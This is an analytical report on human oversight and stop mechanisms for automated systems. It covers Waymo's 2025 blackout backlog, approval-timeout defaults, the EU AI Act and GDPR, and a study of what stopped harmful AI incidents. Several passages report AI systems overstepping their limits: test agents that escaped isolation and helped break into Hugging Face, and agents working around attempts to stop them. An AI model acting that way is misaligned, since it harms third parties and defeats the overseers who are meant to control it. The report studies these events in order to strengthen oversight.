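Governments often defend a controversial algorithm by promising that an official can overrule it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the promise gives false reassurance and makes it easier to keep using a faulty algorithm.

Green cites the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged his sentence because the court had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court answered concerns about the tool's errors partly by pointing out that judges could override it. Green replies that judges often use this discretion in punitive and racially biased ways. He also finds the court's reasoning inconsistent. It praised the scores' potential to improve sentencing, which they could do only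 by changing some sentences, but upheld Loomis's sentence because he would have received the same one without them.

Evidence from other fields supports Green's doubts about accuracy. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In an experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Man and machine* (2026), algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but the algorithm alone was still more accurate.

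An official may also lack the freedom to overrule a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that operators may not overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it proves right. It gives the example of the algorithm that the English exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, but Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

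Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. The EDPS also includes fairness and accountability in its definition of effective oversight. A person harmed by a decision may want to appeal to someone who can listen to reasons, the public may want someone to take responsibility, and people may consent to an automated system only if a human can intervene.

The argument from appeal is the most convincing, partly because appeals can also improve accuracy. The people affected choose which decisions to contest and bring facts the system did not have, so contested decisions probably contain more errors than a random sample. But this supports a right to appeal more than a duty to check every decision, and an appeal helps only if someone can still reverse the decision or repair the harm.

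A reviewer who has neither the time nor the knowledge to catch errors is harder to hold responsible for them. Such a reviewer can be blamed despite having had little control, and would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The officials who chose the system and set the reviewer's workload are often better candidates for responsibility.

Consent can justify some loss of accuracy if people know what they are giving up. Residents of the city Angelova and colleagues studied might accept a misconduct rate 2.4 points higher to have a judge decide. But a government cannot offer people that choice unless it has measured how its reviewers perform.

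## When requests for approval outnumber the people: Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, 2025

Even reviewers with excellent judgement are little help if decisions arrive faster than they can read them. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis sent confirmation requests to the company's remote staff faster than the staff could answer. Cars stopped at intersections to wait, and some blocked emergency crews. Each car's software makes its own driving decisions rather than voting with other cars, but human confirmation could also hold up a committee of models that escalates too many of its questions.

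### Five quiet hours and a surge

Waymo's remote assistance agents respond to requests from its cars but do not drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents do not watch the cars continuously, and a car's software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends an agent a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

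Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. At about 5 pm their requests for approval rose far above the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. The message appears in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint of a *San Francisco Chronicle* report. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. At 8:24 pm Mawakana wrote that all the cars had pulled over or were heading back to base.

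The halt therefore came about 55 minutes after the surge began. It stopped new rides, but a car already waiting in an intersection still needed a response to its request or somebody to move it. Stopping is usually the cautious choice when a car's software is uncertain, but it is not safe in an intersection on a fire engine's route.

Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Some of these stops had causes other than the power cut, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently mistook stops for cars.

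People had to retrieve at least 63 cars, according to SFCTA. That is only 4% of the stops, but at least three cars hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

The city also had trouble telling Waymo about the blocked roads. Its dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. The mayor got through because he could text an executive. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had slowed the hotline too. The cars' requests and the city's complaints therefore delayed each other, much as the blocked drain at Browns Ferry affected both manual and automatic shutdowns.

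Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which supports his view. But the cars are designed to wait until someone answers their requests, so the shortage of staff led to blocked roads.

### How a queue gets out of hand

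Suppose ten reviewers each need two minutes per request, so that together they handle 300 an hour. If 240 requests arrive per hour, they keep up and are idle a fifth of the time. If 400 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After one hour, a new request has 100 others ahead of it and waits

100 / 300 hours = 20 minutes.

If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewers can handle C per hour, then after t hours of overload a new request waits (λ − C)t / C hours. For example, if requests arrive a third faster than the reviewers can handle them, a new request waits 40 minutes after two hours of overload.

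The delays continue after the surge ends. If, after the first hour, requests fall back to 240 an hour, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 60 an hour and need another hour and 40 minutes to catch up.

Such a system gives little warning before a backlog forms. At 240 or even 280 requests an hour, most requests get a quick answer. Beyond 300, the wait keeps growing until requests fall or capacity rises. Waymo does not explain why requests rose at about 5 pm, but five quiet hours followed by a sudden backlog is how a queue behaves when its load passes the limit.

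### Why average load is a poor guide

Requests with unrelated causes, such as a double-parked lorry in front of one car and a fallen branch in front of another, arrive fairly evenly over time. If they average 240 an hour, chance alone would push an hour's total above 300 only about once a year.

In a power cut, many cars send reviewers the same question at the same time. Suppose that once a month, such an event adds 800 requests within ten minutes. The monthly average rises only from 240 requests an hour to about 241. But during those ten minutes, 840 requests arrive and the reviewers answer 50, which leaves 790 unanswered. At five answers a minute, the last car waits more than two and a half hours.

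The useful figure for planning staff is the number of requests that one event could cause at once. The average would give a manager no reason to hire anyone. This is the same problem as a shared error among voters, except that the common cause overloads the human reviewers instead of corrupting the vote.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed in images from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may tell a car to go while it is still blocked.

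### What each remedy costs

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and with this context the cars send fewer requests about dark signals. If this removed half of the 400 hourly requests in the example, the ten reviewers would have time to spare again. However, cars now go ahead in some cases where a person would have told them to wait. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some intersections during the power cut, and a car that treated one of these as an ordinary four-way stop might drive against an officer's signal.

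William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that letting the cars proceed without the extra check could have resolved the jams. He may be right about most intersections, but the 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Waymo does not say how many of them a human confirmed first.

Batch approval lets a person answer many similar requests at once. If each two-minute decision covered 20 cars, ten reviewers could handle 6,000 requests an hour. Marking a whole region as blacked out is similar, since one decision affects every car there. But a wrong answer also affects all 20 cars, and a reviewer can easily miss that one of the 20 intersections has a police officer. Someone therefore has to check that the requests in a batch really are alike.

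A company can also let the system act first and have people review a sample afterwards. If 400 requests arrive each hour, checking 10% of them takes 80 minutes of work, so two reviewers are enough. Reviewers find mistakes only after the system has acted, so this works for changes to a spreadsheet but not for a car entering an intersection.

A veto window, like the bank's 30-minute hold in the payment example, limits how long each request waits. But if 400 requests arrive each hour and the reviewers can read only 300, 100 go ahead unread each hour. A veto window is therefore most useful if the system shows reviewers the riskiest requests first.

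Hiring more staff would preserve the check on every request, but it would be expensive. Keeping pace with 840 requests in ten minutes would take 168 reviewers instead of ten, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do for the rest of the month. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff who normally do other work would cost less than full-time reviewers, but they would need time to start. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that company representatives at a city hearing in March 2026 could not say how many people Waymo had added.

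A bill in California's Senate would limit how many cars one remote operator can monitor. Such a limit would help prevent understaffing on ordinary days, but it would help less in a power cut. If every car sends a request at once and each answer takes two minutes, an agent responsible for 43 cars needs 86 minutes to answer them all. Even with a limit of ten cars, the last one would wait 20 minutes.

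Finally, slower operation reduces requests by taking cars off the road. Waymo did this when it suspended service, but late. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, to help it respond sooner. In the example with 400 requests an hour, stopping new requests after 15 minutes would keep the longest wait to 5 minutes, while stopping them after 55 minutes would let it reach 18. However, people lose their transport, possibly when they need it most. For power cuts, the best combination is probably cars that make fewer requests and an early reduction in service, because neither depends on finding a hundred extra people within minutes.

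Waymo also told the city that it now uses a kind of triage to decide which problems to handle first. This could clear a fire engine's route within minutes while a car in an empty side street waits, but it doesn't add capacity.

### What happens when nobody answers

Every system that asks for approval needs a default for when nobody answers. Waymo's cars waited, while other systems go ahead, cancel the action or ask another person.

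HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes a product that runs AI agents (programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions) on industrial data. By default, a new agent acts without approval. If its owner requires approval but leaves the timeout settings unchanged, the agent waits five minutes for an answer and then continues as if a person had approved. The owner can instead set the agent to skip the action for that round or reject it.

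If the agent continues by default when no one answers, reviewers can only veto a change before the time runs out. In the example with ten reviewers, the wait reaches five minutes a quarter of an hour into the surge. After that, changes start to go ahead because requests have timed out, while the owner thinks people are approving them. One sample question in the documentation makes this more likely. It asks whether a change "was" appropriate although the agent has not yet made it, so a reviewer could reasonably conclude that there is no hurry.

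HiveMQ advises against this default for serious actions. It sorts actions into three "lanes" (autonomous, supervised and controlled) and recommends rejecting controlled actions, such as deleting records, on timeout. The documentation is somewhat inconsistent, because it describes controlled actions as never running without explicit approval but makes the rejection setting optional and lists continuing as the fallback for all lanes. It is therefore safer to set the rejection explicitly.

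Whether to continue depends on how often the action would be wrong and how much harm each mistake does. Let q be the probability that an unreviewed action is wrong, H the harm from carrying out a wrong action, and D the harm from failing to carry out a right one. Continuing is better than rejecting if

qH < (1 − q)D.

If 2% of actions are wrong, continuing makes sense as long as a wrong action does less than 49 times as much harm as failing to take a right one. That may well be true of a small change to an alarm threshold, which someone can reverse in the morning, but it is rarely true of deleting records or sending money.

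This calculation is too optimistic if q comes from ordinary days. Reviewers mostly fail to respond when many requests arrive together, which tends to happen when something unusual has occurred and the system's judgement is less reliable. If q rises to 10% in such a period, the limit falls from 49 to 9, so a default that is sensible on ordinary days can be wrong during these events.

Stopping is not always the cautious default either. In one HiveMQ example, an agent asks to stop a production line because a measurement has failed its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running. This is reasonable if a needless stop is expensive and workers can remove faulty products later. If the fault could injure someone, the line should stop when nobody answers, just as a reactor channel with a dead instrument counts as a vote for shutdown.

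Holding the request works for actions that can wait, such as paying an invoice due next week. It works badly for a car in traffic, because the car is in the way while it waits. Pulling over is a better default there, since it is safer than going or staying. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office, several companies say their cars are often designed to pull over when they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. Pulling over when the staff were merely busy would have cleared some intersections in San Francisco, though a car surrounded by stationary traffic cannot pull over.

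### A proposed protocol for asking a human

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes common rules for these situations. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official status as a standard. According to its front matter, such drafts should be cited only as "work in progress", and this version expires in March 2027.

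In Sato's design, a separate controller enforces the rules, so neither the agent nor the application can skip them. An escalation can start when, for example, a policy requires a human decision or the agent reports that it is unsure. The controller then puts the session into a pending state, in which the agent cannot change anything it manages, and sends a request to the first person on a list. That person can approve the action, with or without constraints, redirect the agent, end the session or defer the decision.

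If the controller cannot reach this person, it tries the next one on the list. If nobody on the list decides within the time allowed, it suspends or ends the session. Sato's rules also let a session return to normal operation after a timeout if its settings permit, so the protocol alone does not guarantee a cautious default.

A list of substitutes helps when one person is asleep, but much less when everyone is busy, because passing the request along does not add reviewers. Holding also lets an attacker who can trigger escalations keep an agent from working, which Sato lists among the design's security risks.

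The most original part of the proposal addresses approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. In an invented example, a purchasing agent sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. At first, the approver spends 45 seconds on each. After the 40th approval, the controller detects that she is taking less than 3 seconds, blocks further approvals and imposes a 30-minute break.

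The example shows why a short queue can be a bad sign. One person handles 80 requests an hour at 45 seconds each and 1,200 at 3 seconds each, so a manager who watches only the backlog would see it disappear just as the checking stopped. The forced break prevents careless approvals, but about 16 more requests would arrive during it at the agent's original pace. Unless the agent asks less often or a colleague takes over, the approver returns to a longer queue and more pressure to hurry.

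Speed is also an uncertain measure of attention, because someone who has read 40 nearly identical orders may need only a glance at the next one. The approval rate is no better, because if 98% of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Nobody could tell the two apart from a few dozen requests unless faulty requests were added on purpose.

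Robotaxi companies have published even less about their remote staff. Senator Markey's office asked seven of them how often these staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. They also assured the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the office's report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended.

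### What regulators asked for

In January 2026 the CPUC asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, how this had affected first responders, and what the company had changed. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars because of "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company disclosed the 1,593 stops but not how long they had lasted, and at the city's hearing in March it again declined to say how long cars had obstructed traffic. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how long the typical wait was.

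Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. Koopman argues instead that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. His argument is stronger, because an earthquake could cut both the power and the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to contact a human for approval.

CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since required companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that another rule penalises companies whose cars are in the way for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay in December would have exceeded this limit, but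 the rule does not penalise a delay of 25 minutes, which can also be fatal.

Answering the telephone quickly helps only if somebody can then move the car. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks in San Francisco, Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Lurie told the state that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed". He asked the state to require working overrides and proof that the cars can handle large-scale incidents.

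## What the law requires: the EU AI Act and other stop rules

San Francisco's mayor asked California to require overrides that work. The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people for jobs or loans, but that requirement does not apply until December 2027. An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts important decisions made without real human involvement. Elsewhere, few AI laws require anyone to stop a system, and those that do rarely specify who should act or how quickly.

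### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that developed a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively during use. The fourth paragraph, part of which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

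- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Clause (d) covers vetoing or overriding a single decision, and clause (e) covers halting the system. Neither requires anyone to review a decision before it takes effect, so a system that acts on its own under supervision can comply. Compliance with clause (b) is hard to guarantee through training, as the trial with physicians trained in AI suggested.

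The Act does not define a safe state, as Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The provider has to work out which state is safe. A program that approves payments can leave them in a queue when it stops, but one that has already sent instructions to other programs may leave those programs running.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, notes that the Act requires providers to build a stop button but doesn't specify who may order its use or on what evidence. The closest rule is Article 26(5), which requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer judges this itself, relying largely on the provider's instructions. A public authority cannot stop a risky system directly, but it can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator may have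 up to 15 working days to comply.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a human quorum of two, so the deployer may not act if either person fails to respond. Like any unanimity rule, it lets fewer false matches through but rejects more true ones. If each checker independently errs in 5% of cases, the pair confirms 0.25% of false matches and rejects almost 10% of true ones.

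The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because officials in these fields are among the most likely users of such systems.

### New dates and unfinished standards

An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

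Technical standards are supposed to make the duties more precise. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the part of the Act the standard covers, which would help with a term as vague as "safe state". In April 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing a framework to guide tests of human oversight, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). When the European Commission proposed the postponement that November, it cited the late standards as a reason. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

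### When a human does not count as the decider

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

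Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't get around the word "solely" by paying an employee to click "confirm" on every decision. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. The EDPS reached a similar view in 2025, though it was describing practice and not interpreting the law. It said that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. It gave the example of police in Durham, England, who had the final say on custody but frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending.

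SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

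The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. A bank that refuses 99% of low scorers presumably draws strongly on the score, but it is much less clear whether a bank that refuses 70% after reading each file does.

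### A loan refused by three models

Suppose a bank uses three of its own models to assess an application for a €15,000 loan. All three produce a refusal because they use the same credit record, which wrongly includes the debts of someone with the same name. If the bank sends the refusal automatically, Article 22 of the GDPR applies, since combining the outputs of three models is still automated processing. The bank needs one of the article's exceptions, and if it relies on contract or consent, it must let the applicant have a person reconsider the refusal.

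This right helps against shared errors because the applicant knows that the debts are not hers and can start a review herself, even though the vote was unanimous. But she has to ask, and the refusal stands until somebody answers. If she needed the money for a particular car, someone else may have bought it by then.

Suppose a clerk must sign each refusal but sees only that all three models recommended it. People give in to a unanimous panel more readily than to a split one, so she will probably sign. Under the authorities' guidelines, her signature does not mean that she made the decision. For that, she would need the credit record, time to read it, and the freedom to lend against the models' recommendation. The bank could check whether she is really deciding by including some refusals it knows to be wrong.

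The law is less clear if the bank buys scores from three agencies and refuses the loan when two of them are low, because the SCHUFA case involved only one score. No single low score is enough for a refusal, so each agency could argue that the bank does not draw strongly on its score. The bank's rule for combining the scores would still be an automated decision, but the applicant might struggle to find out how any agency had scored her.

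From December 2027 the AI Act will add duties that concern the system as a whole. Under clause (d), someone at the bank must be able to reverse this refusal. Under clause (e), someone must be able to stop the system, for example if they find that the credit records mix up people with the same name. The safe state here is to leave applications undecided, because refusing everyone during a halt would protect the bank but harm the applicants.

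The AI Act does not make Article 22 of the GDPR redundant, because a bank might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act with one supervisor watching thousands of automatic refusals. If a clerk really decides each case, Article 22 does not apply, but the bank's models still have to meet Article 14.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping a system sound like a purely engineering problem, when it also depends on who may stop the system, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. He distinguishes four kinds of stop by what each requires.

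Even a simple stop mechanism can fail if nobody uses it. On an escalator, the danger is visible and anyone may press the stop button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

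A chemical plant needs a sequenced stop, because cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or leak operators are trying to prevent. A railway needs a networked stop, in which a passenger can raise the alarm but the driver and controllers have to take account of the other trains.

Perez's fourth kind is the distributed stop, which AI agents need. One can intervene at the model, its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the hardware or the power supply. Different companies often control these, and stopping one may leave the others running. None of these stops recalls a message or payment the agent has already sent. An agent may also work around an attempt to stop it, though Perez found only two such cases among the incidents he studied, one involving a Cruise robotaxi and the other the chatbot Grok.

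### What stopped harmful AI systems

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop a set of coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had registered in advance. AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 of those 1,400 incidents, which left 1,213.

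In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. An apology, repair or withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 were government orders, 41 were court orders and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were technical stops built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

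Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, and what was missing depended on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Share legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
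| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

If these figures are right, giving a regulator the power to suspend systems would help with biased scoring tools and automated fraud, but much less with a driverless car that cannot detect the hazard in front of it.

The 80% share of incidents without a stop does not depend much on how the incidents were coded. It was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and about 86% when Perez resolved contested cases the other way. A bigger problem is that the database collects things that went wrong, so it may omit stops that prevented harm. The figure therefore describes reported incidents, not how often people stop dangerous AI systems in general.

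The 80% share of legal gaps is much less secure, because one coding rule has a large effect on it. Perez treated the spread of AI-generated material such as deepfakes as a legal gap by definition, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable technical filter could count those 249 as technical, and the legal share would then fall to

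(506 − 249) / 632 ≈ 41%.

That recount is extreme, but the headline figure depends on how one classifies deepfakes. The finding about physical harms depends on it much less.

The "possible" category is also broad. Perez classed none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop. Even a fatal 2016 crash, in which a Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, counted as possible to stop because engineers could in principle have built the missing technology.

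The two models used as coders agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they agreed and changed the coding in five. He had deliberately picked hard cases, so the error rate elsewhere is probably lower, but agreement between the models clearly did not guarantee correct coding. The study does not measure whether the 241 stops improved the outcome.

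### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez looked for stop rules in 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding one: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws, a California law and a Vietnamese law. Several of their provisions were not yet in force.

Of the seven, only the EU's Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The Californian rule requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if it knows the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but everyone else can continue to use the system. The Chinese rules allow a service to be suspended, but they mainly control what it tells people.

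Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is the clearest about who must do what. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension. The rule applies only after a serious incident, so it may come too late for the first victims.

The survey leaves out laws that regulate older activities that now use AI, such as driving. Some of the government stops in the incident study came from such laws. For example, California suspended the robotaxi company Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The law for cars and aircraft is therefore more extensive than "seven of forty" suggests. Perez's count is a better guide for a general-purpose agent that works across many industries.

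### Divided power at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated contacted one another, and some 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI discovered only days later that the attackers were its own agents.

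Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them from attacking someone else. OpenAI could have stopped them at the source but did not know it needed to. More legal authority would not have helped either company much during those days, because they lacked a quick way to trace the attack to the agents' owner. The AI Act would probably not have provided one, because it generally exempts testing that takes place before a system reaches the market.

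A month earlier, a technical limit had made a halt wider than the American government ordered. On 12 June the government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to the public model returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

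### The AI Kill Switch Act and Korea's emergency shutdown

Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with one cosponsor. It went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law by early October. The bill would apply to developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after a defined kind of incident.

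The choice of measures is useful because the government can start with a narrow one, but the bill sets no sequence for them. It also does not cover the servers, hardware or power supply. When the government orders a stop, the bill requires developers to preserve the model and its operating data so that investigators can examine them.

Two Californian proposals also failed to become law. Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have a "full shutdown" capability and to consider whether using it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The PAUSE Act would have required a chatbot to stop replying when a user gave a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, and to resume only after a human moderator had reviewed the case. Because only a person could end the pause, a shortage of moderators would have left distressed users waiting without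 a reply.

Korea already has an emergency shutdown rule in a digital services law that it rewrote in 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister may only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could demand the use of a function that no company had to build. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into implementing the shutdown. It also lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

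Most of these rules give someone the power to stop a system without giving them time to use it. Perez proposes addressing this more directly by requiring a delay before certain actions become irreversible. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a storage service would keep deleted files recoverable. The bank's 30-minute hold in the payment example would become a legal duty. The requirement would also slow every legitimate transfer it covered, so Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait and exempt those where delay is dangerous.

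## How the cases compare: who may stop, how much, how fast and for how long

Perez's waiting periods would give people time to stop an automated system, but designers must still decide who may stop it and what happens afterwards. The designers in this report's cases made very different choices. In the table, the time available is the time until the point of no return.

| Case | Who may stop it | Scope | Time available | Time taken | Safe state | Default on silence | Who may restart |
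|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem 1, 25 February 1983 | Control-room operators | The whole reactor | About 90 seconds to trip the turbine, in the worst case | 25 seconds to trip the reactor | Rods in the core, with cooling | The reactor runs on if the automatic trip fails | The operations manager, after a review (under the rules adopted later) |
| Flight 1829 | The pilots | The stall protection | Unknown | 88 seconds to level off, 55 minutes to end the protection | None in flight | The nose keeps dropping | Nobody during the flight |
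| Balancer, version 6 pools | Balancer's team or its monitoring system | Pools still in their pause window | None for the first victim, then unknown | About 20 minutes from the first alert | Paused pools that allow simple withdrawals | Trading continues | The pause lapses after the window closes |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | 9 of 12 council members | One thief's ether | Until the thief moved it | 2 to 3 days | Ether at a holding address | The thief keeps the ether | Token holders, subject to a court |
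| Polymarket with UMA | Anyone who posts a bond | One market's payout | 2 hours to 2 days | Up to 2 days to object, then 2 to 4 days to vote | Payment on hold | The market pays out | UMA's token holders |
| Bail decisions | The judge | One defendant | Until the judge rules | Not measured | None, since detention also does harm | No decision | No pause to end |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Waymo | The city's whole service | None for cars already in the way | About 55 minutes from the surge | Parked off the road | Cars wait where they are | Waymo |
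| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | One output or the whole system | Not specified | Not specified | Required but not defined | Set only for biometric matches | Not specified |

Polymarket was the only case in which the time to act was fixed in advance, because its oracle delays every payout. The Lufthansa pilots, Balancer's team and Arbitrum's council all had to act without knowing how long they had.

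In most of the cases, the system carries on if nobody acts. Liu (2026), in *LERA*, calls this "Default-Execute" and proposes "Default-Block" instead, in which a gate would prevent every action until a separate judgement had opened it. Liu does not test the idea. It would be dangerous for protective actions, since a reactor trip should never wait for approval. Default-Block suits actions that can wait and that do serious harm when wrong, such as large payments.

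### Five scopes and three kinds of authority

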